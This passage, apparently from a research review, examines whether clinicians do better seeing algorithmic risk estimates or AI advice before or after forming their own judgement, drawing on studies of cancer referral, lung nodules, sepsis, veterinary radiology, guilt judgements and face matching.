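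Two GPs can agree with the threshold equally often for different reasons, or differ only because one refers more readily. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell patients who need referral from those who do not, called discrimination, from the general inclination to refer, called response bias. It starts from two rates. The hit rate is the share of patients above the threshold whom the GP refers, and the false-alarm rate is the share of those below it whom she refers. The usual measures are

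discrimination: *d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

response bias: *c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)].

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher *d′* means better discrimination, and a negative *c* means the GP tends to refer. The table shows two invented GPs.

| | Refers readily | Refers sparingly |
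|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 50% | 10% |
| Discrimination, *d′* | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Response bias, *c* | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| Agreement with threshold if 12 of 20 patients are above it | 74% | 66% |
| Agreement with threshold if 1 of 20 patients is above it | 52% | 88% |

The GPs discriminate equally well, but which of them agrees with the threshold more often depends on the mixture of patients. The GP who refers readily agrees more often than the other in a set like the one Kostopoulou and colleagues used, where 12 of 20 cases were above the threshold, but much less often in a surgery where few patients exceed it. The percentage of appropriate decisions alone therefore cannot show whether an estimate helped GPs to distinguish patients above the threshold from those below it or only made them refer more or less.

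The distinction also matters for the order of presentation. If GPs who see low estimates from the start refer fewer patients, both with and without cancer, their hit rate and false-alarm rate will both fall. *c* will rise while *d′* stays the same. In a set with many healthy patients, this would look like an improvement even though the GPs were missing more cancers.

*Determinants of Physicians' Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, published in October 2025, examined why some GPs refer more readily than others. The researchers gave 200 GPs nine slightly adapted cases from the earlier set. Three had a risk of 1% to 2%, three of 5% to 9%, and three of 21% to 40%. For each case, the GPs first said how likely they were to refer and then rated the risk as negligible, low, medium or high. After seeing QCancer's estimate, they could revise both answers. Later they rated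 the benefits and harms of referral at each level of risk.

The article reports neither *d′* nor *c* for these GPs. The researchers asked about risk and willingness to refer separately, and found that GPs' values predicted referral even after accounting for their risk ratings. At a given level of risk, GPs were more likely to refer if they saw more benefit to patients or thought missing a cancer was much worse than referring too many people. The researchers found no evidence that the estimate weakened the influence of these values.

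The GPs also said how many referrals of people without cancer they would accept to find one cancer. The median was 33. If that is the ratio at the referral threshold, the threshold is a risk of one in 34, or 2.9%, which is close to NICE's figure. But 34 of the 200 GPs would accept 90 or more, which implies a threshold of about 1%. Referring a patient with a 2% risk is correct by their values but a mistake by the 3% standard. These answers did not predict how readily the GPs referred patients in the experiment, so they are weak evidence of the thresholds GPs actually apply.

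The estimate had much the same effect as in 2022. GPs left their referral rating unchanged in 75% of answers, lowered it in 268 and raised it in 176. Agreement with the threshold rose from 68.7% to 74.7% when "uncertain" answers were counted as wrong (odds ratio 1.52). When those answers were excluded, it rose from 84.6% to 86.5%, which was not statistically significant in the conventional test, although a Bayesian analysis suggested an improvement. Three quarters of the overall gain involved a change into or out of "uncertain". Answers in favour of referral hardly changed, from 1,168 to 1,156, while answers against it rose from 341 to 408.

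Neither experiment shows what would have happened with simultaneous presentation, because every GP answered before seeing the estimate. Kostopoulou and colleagues suggest that the GPs' own risk estimates may have anchored their decisions, and that the algorithm might have had more influence if the GPs had not stated those estimates first. The 2025 study changed the questions, asking for a referral decision before a category of risk, and the results were similar. But those GPs had also committed themselves to an answer, so the comparison does not test the effect of commitment. The 3% rate of reversals is not evidence that the sequential order protects GPs from bad advice, because the rate might have been the same in the other order and none of the advice counted as bad.

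### Scoring decisions with the algorithm that gave the advice

In both experiments, QCancer produced the estimate that GPs saw and also determined whether the patient's risk was above 3%, and therefore whether referral was correct. A GP who followed the estimate and applied the threshold was always scored as correct, and this circular scoring can make worthless advice look useful.

Suppose an algorithm displays a risk of 1% or 10% depending on a coin toss. GPs who judge 1,000 patients on their own will agree with it about 500 times. If they then see its estimates and change their minds in a fifth of the disagreements, they will agree with it about 600 times. If the algorithm's output is the standard for an appropriate decision, the share of appropriate decisions has risen from about 50% to 60%, but patients are no better off.

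In a validation study on a separate group of patients, QCancer gave a higher risk to those with cancer than to those without it about 90% of the time. Apart from some incidental detail, the descriptions contained only clinical features that QCancer takes into account. In the 2025 study, each one ended by stating that the patient had no other symptoms and that the examination was normal. The GPs therefore had almost no relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and its estimate was probably the best available figure for such a patient. The rise in agreement is reasonable evidence that GPs can use a good estimate to get closer to the threshold, but it does not test whether the estimate is good.

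The circularity affects some of the results and not others:

- It fully determines the scoring of "appropriate" referrals in both experiments.
- It also affects the finding that GPs learned. Their first estimates were 17.3 points from QCancer's on average in the first session and 15.7 in the second, which shows that they learned to predict QCancer. They became more accurate only to the extent that QCancer is accurate.
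- "Overestimating" and "underestimating" likewise mean giving a higher or lower figure than QCancer.
- It does not affect how often GPs changed their answers, how far they moved towards the advice or how their values predicted referral, because none of these measures requires a correct answer.

This is a severe limitation for a study of automation bias. The advice was right by definition in every case, so no estimate could be misleading and no correct decision could be overturned by wrong advice. The 18 reversals away from the threshold in 2022 therefore can't be attributed to wrong advice. For example, a GP might have intended to refer a patient whose risk she put at 20%, then changed her mind when she saw an estimate of 4%, even though 4% still called for referral.

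Mrs Ward's problem could not arise in these experiments either, because the GPs had no important information that the calculator lacked. The results therefore cannot show whether the GPs would have used such information.

Circular scoring would also bias a comparison of the two orders. People may follow an estimate more closely when they see it from the start. If so, simultaneous presentation would score higher whether the estimates were good or bad, because agreement with the algorithm raises the score. Researchers could not then detect the errors that the sequential order is supposed to prevent.

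### When a small error crosses the threshold

Even a standard independent of the algorithm has a problem near the 3% referral threshold. Suppose a patient's true risk is 3.5% and the calculator displays 2.5%. The difference is ten cancers per 1,000 such patients, but it changes the correct decision, so a researcher would call the estimate misleading. If another patient's true risk is 40% and the calculator displays 20%, the error is 20 times as large, but the estimate does not count as misleading because it still supports referral.

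We can use the values implied by the 3% threshold to work out how much these errors matter. If the harm of one unnecessary referral counts as 1, the expected loss from a wrong decision about a patient with risk *p* is the absolute difference between *p* ÷ 3% and 1.

| True risk | Estimate | Error in points | Misleading at 3%? | Expected loss if the GP follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 2.5% | 1 | Yes | 0.17 |
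| 2.5% | 3.5% | 1 | Yes | 0.17 |
| 5% | 1% | 4 | Yes | 0.67 |
| 40% | 2% | 38 | Yes | 12.3 |
| 40% | 20% | 20 | No | 0 |

Counting misleading estimates gives the first and fourth rows equal weight, although following the estimate is about 74 times as harmful in the fourth. Mrs Ward's case is in the third row. If most of a study's misleading estimates lie near the threshold, GPs could be misled often but do little harm.

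Researchers also can't easily tell which side of the threshold such a patient is on. To measure a risk of about 3% to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence, they would need around 4,500 patients with the same features. The 2022 experiment also rounded the risks it displayed to whole numbers, so scores of 2.6% and 3.4% would both have appeared as 3 out of 100, although the scoring rule required a different decision for each.

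The 2025 study included no case with a risk between 2% and 5%, so a small error in QCancer could not have changed which decision counted as correct. The study therefore provides little evidence about how GPs handle borderline patients, but this limitation is acceptable in an experiment on misleading estimates. In a matched pair, the correct and misleading estimates should lie well apart on opposite sides of the threshold, with the patient's risk clearly on one side.

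Guidelines also differ in the risk thresholds they use. *Lung cancer screening with low-dose CT*, a recommendation from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging, describes how guidelines classify nodules, which are small round spots on a lung scan. Some experts consider annual screening sufficient only if the risk of cancer within a year is below 1%, while others accept up to 6%. Waiting a year when the estimated risk is 4% would therefore be correct only under the higher threshold.

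### Confirmed diagnoses

The obvious way to avoid circular scoring is to find out who had cancer. *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Assessment of Indeterminate Pulmonary Nodules Detected with CT* (Kim, Oke and colleagues, 2022) did this for 300 lung nodules, half of them malignant. Tissue samples established the diagnosis where they were available. Otherwise, the researchers counted a nodule as benign if it disappeared or kept the same diameter for two years. Six radiologists and six lung specialists estimated the risk of cancer and recommended what to do next. They then saw the tool's score from 1 to 10, with a chart of what each score meant, and answered again, so this design was also sequential.

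The readers' area under the curve rose from 0.82 to 0.89, and all 12 improved. Kim and colleagues also counted errors at two risk thresholds from American guidelines, 5% and 65%. The guidelines recommend monitoring with further scans below 5%, and either functional imaging such as PET or a non-surgical biopsy between 5% and 65%. Above 65%, surgeons can consider operating.

| Result, out of 1,800 readings of each kind | Before the score | After the score |
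|---|---|---|
| Cancers rated below 5% | 107 | 38 |
| Benign nodules rated at 5% or more | 1,126 | 1,039 |
| Cancers not rated above 65% | 854 | 664 |
| Benign nodules rated above 65% | 228 | 181 |

The diagnosis did not depend on the tool, so these gains are not circular. But they may not all be due to the tool, since no group looked at the scans a second time without the score. Optellum, which makes the tool, funded the study and employed one of the authors, although authors without ties to the company analysed the data.

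The diagnosis shows whether a patient had cancer, not whether the reader chose well. If 100 nodules each have a 4% risk on all the available evidence, the guideline recommends monitoring every one. About four will turn out to be malignant, and those four will count as errors in the study even if the reader followed the guideline perfectly. Likewise, the 854 cancers not rated above 65% count as false negatives, but readers rated 747 of them in the range where the guideline recommends PET or a biopsy, which could well be the right next step.

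The mix of cases also distorts probabilities. The tool's makers set its score bands for a population in which 30% of nodules are malignant, but half of those in the study were. A nodule with a 5% risk in the makers' population would have about an 11% risk in the study, if the selection of cases had changed nothing else. A reader who gave the risk appropriate to her clinic would therefore have given too low an estimate for the study. Kim and colleagues told readers that cancer was unusually common in the set, which may have helped them adjust but may also have inflated their estimates.

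Two years without growth does not completely rule out cancer, because some tumours grow very slowly. The readers also had no clinical information, such as age or smoking history, so they had little chance to catch a misleading score by using facts that the tool ignored. Using such facts is Dr Rees's main protection. The standard would allow errors on nodules with misleading scores to be counted separately, but the published error counts do not separate them from the rest.

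### Expert panels and expert answer keys

Some treatment decisions cannot be checked against a later diagnosis. Doctors treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, must choose how much fluid to give and whether to use drugs that raise blood pressure. A patient may die after excellent treatment or survive poor treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, therefore asked five intensive care specialists to judge the possible treatments for six complex patients. Before the experiment began, and without seeing the AI's advice, the specialists rated all 14 to 16 options for each patient from 1 (most likely to harm) to 7 (most likely to help).

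The researchers then recruited 228 American critical care physicians. Without advice, the physicians chose one of the options with the highest rating in 47.1% of decisions. When shown a single recommended treatment, they did so in 56.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. They often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, such as the same amount of fluid with a different decision about drugs, and these changes frequently improved on the advice.

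Scoring the physicians by their agreement with the AI would have reversed this result. They chose the exact treatment the AI recommended in 26.8% of decisions, so nearly three quarters of their answers would have counted as errors, including many that the specialists rated best. The experiment shows why an independent standard is necessary when the advice may be poor. However, it tested a choice of treatment, so it does not show how physicians would respond to a probability.

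A panel of five specialists with similar training may share a mistaken belief, and a physician who knows better will then score lower. The main measure is also strict because its cut-off counted only one to four options per patient as optimal, while at least three had ratings suggesting they would probably help. A physician who chose the second-best treatment scored the same as one who chose a harmful one. Sivaraman and colleagues had originally planned to analyse the full ratings, and when they did, the tests gave consistent results. They call the panel's scores an imperfect proxy for the outcome that matters, patient survival.

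Susanto, Lyell and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Cardiovascular Risk Assessment by General Practitioners in Resource-Constrained Indonesian Settings*, also relied on experts, but the advice and the standard were much less separate. In their randomised trial, 102 Indonesian doctors assessed the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke for nine invented patients. Each doctor had no support for three patients, an established American calculator for three and a supposed AI for three. The advice appeared beside the case, at the same time.

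The doctors chose the correct risk category for 44.1% of patients without support, 45.8% with the calculator and 70.9% with the supposed AI. A GP on the research team had actually written the supposed AI's output, and three cardiologists had reviewed it. The same four people decided on the correct answers, starting from clinical guidelines and moving some patients to another category because of factors such as family history or obesity.

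The advice and the answer key therefore came from the same judgements, much as QCancer supplied both in the British experiments. The gain of 27 percentage points shows that doctors will often accept expert advice presented as a calculator's output, but not that an AI would give such advice. Even with the advice, doctors chose the wrong category for 29% of patients, so they often rejected or overlooked advice that was correct by the standard.

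The comparison with the real calculator is even harder to interpret. The calculator uses only traditional risk factors, but the answer key also reflected others. Where the experts moved a patient to another category because of those other factors, the calculator could be "wrong" just because it followed a different rule. Doctors may also have ignored the calculator when it was right, and the totals do not separate the two explanations.

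The effects on treatment were mixed. Doctors chose the appropriate statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, for 35.3% of patients without support and 64.4% with the supposed AI. But correct decisions about aspirin, which the advice also covered, fell from 67.3% to 62.7%, and those about drugs for high blood pressure rose from 80.1% to 84.3%, and neither change was statistically significant. The advice did not mention referral for further tests, and correct referrals fell from 65.0% to 57.2%, which was not significant in the direct comparison. Guideline-based scoring also depends on the boundaries between risk categories, which were 5%, 7.5% and 20%. Putting a patient with a 7.6% risk in the category just below was a trivial error, but it counted as much as calling a high-risk patient low-risk.

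Researchers could test the two orders on cancer referrals without using QCancer's advice as its own standard. They would calculate each patient's risk from the complete description, then again with one important symptom missing. Every GP would see the complete description, but the estimate shown to half of them would leave out the symptom, as in Mrs Ward's case. The advice could then be wrong for a reason that GPs had a fair chance of noticing, whether they saw it with the case or after making their own judgement. Any errors in QCancer would still affect the complete calculation, so a sample of real patients with known diagnoses would be a useful check.

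## Direct comparisons of the two orders with images and risk scores

Searches of the medical and computing literature found no experiment that presented matched pairs of correct and misleading risk estimates to clinicians in both orders and scored their decisions against a guideline. The QCancer studies, including *Determinants of Physicians’ Referrals for Suspected Cancer Given a Risk-Prediction Algorithm*, are the closest in subject, but every GP in them answered before seeing the estimate.

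Outside medicine, researchers have varied when people see a risk score. In 2019 Green and Chen asked people to predict, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely defendants were to miss a court date or face a new arrest before trial. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) report in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* that predictions were most accurate when people made their own, then saw the algorithm's and revised their own. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) call that gain marginal in *Who Goes First?*. They add that a similar 2021 experiment detected neither anchoring nor any difference in performance between the orders. The participants in both experiments were lay people, who may treat a score differently from professionals with established routines.

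Three experiments with other kinds of advice give more detail. In each, it helps to distinguish how often people erred after wrong advice, how well they used correct advice, and how accurate they were overall.

### Veterinary radiologists and X-rays of dogs

Fogliato and colleagues tested professionals on their everyday work. Nineteen veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company, each read 40 X-rays of dogs. For each X-ray, they marked each of 33 possible findings as present or absent and noted whether they would want a colleague's opinion. An AI gave a percentage for every finding and put a red triangle beside those it rated at 60% or more.

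Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output with the X-ray. The other eight completed the list first, then clicked a button to reveal the output and could change their answers. The two groups had similar experience. The reference standard came from earlier readings by 10 to 13 radiologists, and the researchers counted a finding as present if at least half of them had reported it.

Radiologists who saw the output from the start agreed with the AI on 91% of findings, compared with 89% in the sequential group. The gap looks small because the AI flagged only 11% of findings, so a radiologist who marked every finding absent would also have agreed with it 89% of the time. The flagged findings are more informative, and radiologists reported 71% of them in the simultaneous order and 65% in the sequential order. The researchers used one-sided tests for agreement and counted any *p*-value below 0.1 as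 significant, so these differences (*p* = 0.04 and 0.07) met a looser standard of evidence than usual.

The red triangle seems to have influenced radiologists separately from the AI's percentage. When the AI put a finding at 55% to 59%, just too low for a triangle, radiologists in the simultaneous group reported it 20% of the time. At 60% to 65%, they reported it 48% of the time. In the sequential group the figures were 25% and 40%, a rise about half as large. The AI's percentages differ little between the two ranges, so a radiologist who read them as probabilities would have had little reason to report the finding so much more often.

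This may matter for risk calculators. If a program printed every risk above 3% in red, it would mark those risks as high as well as giving the number, and seeing that mark early might sway GPs more than seeing only the number early. The experiment did not test this, because no group saw the percentages without the triangles.

The researchers also compared errors after right and wrong advice, but only for findings on which they expected radiologists to agree, where the reference standard is most reliable.

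| Share of findings judged wrongly | AI shown with the X-ray | AI shown after a first judgement |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong (findings with low expected disagreement) | 38% | 34% |
| AI right (findings with low expected disagreement) | 4% | 6% |
| All findings | 9% | 10% |

Asking for a judgement first went with fewer errors after wrong advice and more errors after right advice, as anchoring predicts. But the estimates are imprecise, and both differences could be due to chance. After wrong advice, the difference was 4 points, with a rough 95% interval, based on the published standard errors, from 5 points more errors to 13 points fewer. After right advice, the difference was only 2 points.

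The AI's error rates across all 1,320 findings imply more than four false alarms, the less worrying kind of error, for every finding it missed. Mrs Ward's calculator makes the opposite error, falsely reassuring her doctor. Of the low-disagreement findings that the AI missed, the radiologists also missed 27% in the simultaneous order and 25% in the sequential order, with standard errors of 4 and 7 percentage points. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence on whether making a judgement first protects against false reassurance.

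The sequential group hardly used the AI. Its members changed 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about nine each, and adopted the AI's answer in only about 5% of the cases where it differed from their own. This is why they made fewer errors after wrong advice. Because their final answers were nearly the same as their unaided ones, the experiment comes close to comparing radiologists who had an AI with radiologists who had none.

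Radiologists may defend a diagnosis once they have recorded it, or they may have kept their answers because changing them took extra effort. The GPs in the cancer studies had to answer again after seeing the estimate, and they changed about a quarter of their referral ratings. The veterinary radiologists could move on after a brief look at the AI's output, and many spent very little time on it. The tasks differ in too many ways for this comparison to show which explanation is right, but if a hospital copied the veterinary procedure, its doctors might skip reviewing the AI's output.

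Overall accuracy was 91% in the simultaneous group, 90% in the sequential group and 94% for the AI alone. Accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present, so a radiologist who marked everything absent would have scored 93%. A more useful measure is the share of reported findings that were present, which was 42% in the simultaneous group, 39% in the sequential group and 52% for the AI. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant. Both groups missed slightly fewer of the findings that were present than the AI did.

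Seeing the AI first also made radiologists agree with one another more. Agreement was 0.55 in the simultaneous group and 0.49 in the sequential group, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The higher agreement could mean that more radiologists reached the correct answer or that more of them copied the same mistake.

The researchers also checked whether the order mattered more for some findings than for others. Radiologists reported 76% of the AI-flagged findings that need no urgent treatment in the simultaneous order and 65% in the sequential order. For findings that need immediate care, the figures were 67% and 65%. Perhaps radiologists examined the image more carefully when a mistake could be fatal. The order may matter less when the stakes are higher, but the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the participants knew that no dog's treatment depended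 on their answers.

#### Time and second opinions

The researchers expected the sequential order to take longer, but the two groups took about the same time, averaging 189 and 191 seconds per image. The slowest radiologist took about six times as long as the fastest, and the data are compatible with a real difference of more than a minute between the orders. If the sequential group saved time by ignoring the AI, a procedure that made them consider its output would probably be slower.

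Radiologists in both groups requested a second opinion on about 1% of findings, but in different situations. When they reported something the AI had not flagged, they requested one 11% of the time in the simultaneous group and 6% in the sequential group. For findings that need immediate care, the rates were 22% and 9%. When the radiologist and the AI both reported a finding, the sequential group requested second opinions more often, at 3% compared with 1% in the simultaneous group.

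These requests matter because a colleague can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient, which the accuracy figures do not count. The simultaneous group seems to have treated disagreement with the AI as a warning, as a hospital would want, but it also seems to have treated agreement as confirmation, so nobody would have checked the mistakes its members shared with the AI. Request rates varied greatly between radiologists, and some never asked for a second opinion. With 19 participants, the difference between the groups may reflect who happened to be in each.

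Radiologists in the simultaneous group found the AI useful on 36% of images, against 17% in the sequential group. The gap was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and as large as 30 for the last five. The sequential group may have lost interest in advice that always arrived after they had done the work, and might have used it even less in a longer experiment.

### Lay judgements of guilt

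Agudo and colleagues ran two experiments modelled on RisCanvi, a tool that estimates whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see its assessment first and then confirm or modify it. The participants were members of the public judging invented defendants, so neither experiment is clinical.

In the first, 150 people in Spain read about three crimes. For each crime, they saw seven witness statements that all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence. A supposed AI then rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

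Participants answered twice per case, rating the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. One group first confirmed or modified the AI's assessment and then gave a personal judgement with the AI no longer on the screen. The other group gave a personal judgement before seeing the AI's assessment and then confirmed or modified it. The table shows the share who were right in the case where the AI was wrong.

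| | AI's assessment first | Own judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 34.2% (confirming or modifying the AI) | 66.2% (own judgement) |
| Second answer | 36.8% (own judgement) | 43.2% (confirming or modifying the AI) |

The researchers emphasise the gap between the two personal judgements, 66.2% against 36.8%. This gap shows that wrong advice does harm that lasts after the advice has left the screen. But it doesn't show that the sequential order leads to better decisions, because the people who scored 66.2% had not yet seen any advice.

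The orders can be compared fairly on final answers, which were right for 43.2% of those who judged first and 36.8% of those who saw the AI first. A rough 95% interval for this 6-point difference includes zero, running from about 9 points in favour of showing the AI first to 22 points in favour of judging first. The researchers instead compared the answers each group gave with the AI on the screen, which were right for 43.2% and 34.2% respectively, and also found no significant difference.

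Of the 74 people who judged first, 49 were right before they saw the AI's assessment and only 32 were right afterwards, so at least 17 abandoned a correct judgement within moments of recording it. Ordinary inconsistency is unlikely to explain this drop, because people who answer at random the second time correct some mistakes as well as making new ones.

Only ten of them ended up agreeing with the AI, while 32 chose "medium". Wrong advice mostly made people unsure, so counting only those who followed the AI would have missed most of the damage. The "uncertain" option in the GP studies raises a similar problem.

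The experiment does not show which order helps people make better use of correct advice. Among those who saw the AI first, 63.2% gave correct personal judgements in both of the cases where the AI was right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. But here again, those who judged first had not yet seen the advice, and there is no published figure for how many of them were right after seeing it.

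The second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements, and the AI was wrong in three of the cases. This time participants gave their personal judgement as a number from 0 to 100. When the witnesses pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, the average probability of guilt was 18 among people who had not seen the AI's assessment and 28 among those who had. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 and 71. These shifts of nine or ten points left the average judgement on the correct side of the scale, but a shift of that size could easily move a risk estimate across a referral threshold.

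Correct advice moved the averages by only two to four points, and those differences were not statistically significant. The researchers take this to mean that correct AI support helps less than one might expect. But the five witnesses all agreed, so people could do well without help and had little to gain from it. Clinicians are more likely to need a risk calculator when the evidence is hard to interpret.

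The AI was wrong in three cases. With its assessment on the screen, 29.5% of participants who saw it first and 31.3% of those who judged first were right in all three. Judging first made no detectable difference. This comparison again covers answers given while the AI's assessment was visible. The two groups gave their final answers on different scales, so the experiment has no direct comparison of final accuracy.

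The lesson for clinicians is that recording a correct judgement does not guarantee that a person will keep it. The rates themselves do not transfer to clinical practice, because the participants had no training to rely on and had seen the AI make few or no mistakes, while a GP has years of experience with symptoms and some idea of what a calculator leaves out. People may also defer more in real work than in an experiment. Officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it labels high-risk go on to reoffend. An official who changes its assessment needs a second person's approval, which is a reason to leave it alone that no participant had.

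### Face matching

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked people to decide whether two photographs showed the same man. The experiment used real predictions from a working AI, which were correct for 92.5% of the pairs, although this task was not clinical either.

Eighty-six people recruited online each judged 120 pairs: 40 without advice, 40 with the AI's prediction beside the photographs, and 40 in a version of the sequential order. In that version they answered first and saw the prediction only if it contradicted their answer, in which case they had to answer again. The researchers rotated the conditions so that each pair appeared in all three. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong but not how often.

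Kokje and colleagues report that over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) fell from 2.12% of all decisions with simultaneous advice to 0.90% when people judged first. Rejection of right advice also fell, from 5.58% to 4.01%. Asking for a judgement first therefore seems to have reduced both errors.

But in a further 1.92% of decisions, people who judged first gave the same wrong answer as the AI. The AI then displayed nothing, so these shared errors do not count as over-reliance, although the same mistake does count when advice is simultaneous. Adding the shared errors, and dividing by the number of pairs on which the AI was right or wrong, gives comparable error rates.

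| Share of pairs judged wrongly | Prediction shown with the faces | Prediction shown after a first judgement, on disagreement only |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 28% | 38% |
| AI right | 6.0% | 4.3% |
| All pairs | 7.7% | 6.8% |

This reverses the pattern among the veterinary radiologists. Judging first led to more errors when the AI was wrong and fewer when it was right. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. Both kinds of advice were better than none.

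The first judgements help to explain the result. On the pairs that the AI got wrong, people's first answers were wrong 26% of the time. They could not correct these errors, because the trial ended if their answer matched the AI's. Another 12% of the time, people answered correctly at first but switched after learning that the AI's answer was different. When the wrong prediction was visible from the start, the error rate was only two or three percentage points higher than for the unaided first answers. Perhaps people find it easier to ignore a label shown with every pair than a message that their answer conflicts with the AI's.

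Kokje and colleagues point out that people do better on the AI's wrong predictions when they judge first, if the pairs where their first answer matched the AI's are left out. This comparison is unfair because it removes the hardest decisions from the judge-first condition but keeps them in the other, where people would probably have found the same faces confusing.

The unfavourable result is also based on little data. The AI was 92.5% accurate, so it was wrong about nine of the 120 pairs of faces, and each participant saw only three wrong predictions in each condition. Those nine may not be typical of an AI's mistakes, so other photographs could produce a different result.

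The participants were quite good at telling when to change their minds. They switched in 59% of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, but in only 16% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. They could look at the faces again, and some of the AI's mistakes were probably obvious on a second look. A GP who sees a surprising estimate and doesn't know how the calculator produced it has less information for judging whether it is wrong.

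Participants were also more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. A clinician who accepts right advice and corrects their own mistake may therefore remain uneasy, and might delay a referral or order further tests before acting. The researchers did not measure confidence in the simultaneous condition, so the lower confidence may be unrelated to when the advice was shown.

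In the face-matching experiment, people who judged first changed their answer in 44% of disagreements, compared with about 5% among the veterinary radiologists. The face matchers had to enter a second answer, while the radiologists could leave theirs unchanged. Requiring a second answer might therefore influence the result as much as the order does, but neither experiment varied that requirement.

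In two other experiments by the same group, people could ask for information without judging first. In one, 80 participants could request the AI's prediction and did so for 27% of pairs. Overall, they were about as accurate as when the prediction was always visible, but slightly less accurate on the pairs the AI got right. In the other, 77 people always saw the prediction and could request the AI's similarity score for the faces. They requested it for 13% of pairs, apparently when they doubted the prediction, and the score did not make them more accurate. Neither experiment recorded an answer before the advice, so they don't test whether committing to an answer first protects people.

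An earlier study by Buçinca and colleagues is often cited in favour of judging first. Lay people chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who answered before seeing a wrong AI suggestion did better than those who saw it from the start. The face-matching result shows that judging first does not always help, especially if the software gives no warning when the person and the algorithm make the same mistake. It does not refute the earlier finding, because the tasks and the advice were different.

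### How the algorithm's accuracy decides the better order

Showing the estimate after the clinician's own judgement may reduce errors when the advice is wrong but not reduce errors overall, because wrong advice may be rare. Suppose GPs who see the estimate with the case decide wrongly for 50% of patients with misleading estimates and 10% of patients with correct ones. Suppose also that asking for their judgement first changes these rates to 30% and 14%. Asking first would then prevent 20 errors per 100 misleading estimates and add 4 per 100 correct ones. The table applies these invented rates to 1,000 patients and varies only how often the calculator is right.

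| Correct estimates | Errors prevented by judging first | Errors added by judging first | Total errors, estimate with the case | Total errors, judgement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 60 | 28 | 220 | 188 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 180 | 172 |
| 90% | 20 | 36 | 140 | 156 |
| 95% | 10 | 38 | 120 | 148 |

The GPs react to each kind of estimate in the same way in every row, yet the better order changes between 80% and 90%. In the notation of the inequality introduced earlier, where *a* is the reduction in the error rate on misleading estimates and *b* the increase on correct ones, the two orders produce equally many errors when

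share of misleading estimates = *b* ÷ (*a* + *b*).

Here that is 4 ÷ 24, or one estimate in six. If the calculator misleads more often than that, judging first is better.

For the veterinary radiologists, *a* was 4 points and *b* was 2, so judging first would have reduced errors only if the AI had been wrong about more than a third of the findings. The AI was wrong about 6% of them, which fits the slightly higher accuracy of the simultaneous group, although *a* and *b* are both too uncertain to support a firm threshold. The three breast radiologists in Barinov's study also did best in the simultaneous order.

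In the face-matching experiment, both effects were reversed. Judging first raised the error rate by 9 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 1.7 points when the AI was right, so it produced fewer errors overall as long as the AI was wrong less than about 15% of the time. Higher AI accuracy therefore favoured sequential advice in this experiment but simultaneous advice in the other. To choose an order, a hospital needs to know both its calculator's accuracy and how its clinicians respond to right and wrong estimates under the exact procedure it plans to use.

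Those responses may change with accuracy. Kokje and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied more on a more accurate algorithm without being told how accurate it was. GPs with an excellent calculator may therefore be more likely to be misled by its rare mistakes, which would make *a* larger. In the last row of the table, though, a larger *a* could not offset the errors that the sequential order adds. That order adds 4 errors per 100 correct estimates, so it would have to prevent 76 per 100 misleading ones to break even, but GPs who see the estimate first make only 50. If *b* were 1 point instead of 4, preventing 20 would be just enough.

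With an accurate calculator, the choice of order thus depends heavily on a small increase in errors when the estimate is correct, which is hard to measure. Researchers would need about 15,000 decisions with correct estimates in each order to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 10% to 11%, and more if each clinician made several of the decisions. An experiment that found a large drop in errors when estimates were misleading, and no significant change when they were correct, could easily have missed an increase big enough to outweigh the gain.

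The totals also weight all errors equally. At 90% accuracy, judging first prevents 20 errors and adds 36, so it would still do less harm if the errors it prevented were on average more than 1.8 times as serious as those it added. If the prevented errors were missed cancers and the added ones unnecessary referrals, judging first would do much less harm, because the 3% threshold implies that one missed cancer is as serious as about 32 unnecessary referrals. But some of the added errors would also be missed cancers, because GPs could stick to a low first estimate when the calculator correctly shows a high one.

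## The order of advice when the adviser is a language model

A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can list possible diagnoses, argue for and against each, suggest tests and answer objections. Its output depends on everything the clinician has typed, whereas a risk calculator displays the same estimate whatever the clinician has written down. Whether clinicians record their own judgement before or after seeing the model's advice can therefore affect the advice as well as their judgement.

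### A written argument instead of a number

Reasons can make a mistake easier to catch. Dr Rees could not tell from the calculator's 1% that it left out Mrs Ward's weight loss. A language model working from the same coded record might have written that she probably had an irritable bowel, because her bowel habit had changed and she had no other worrying symptoms. Dr Rees had just heard about the weight loss, so he could have seen that the argument rested on a false premise.

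Reasons can also make a mistake more persuasive. A model given a note of the weight loss might attribute it to a change in diet, and Dr Rees might accept an explanation he would not have thought of himself. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, confident language makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

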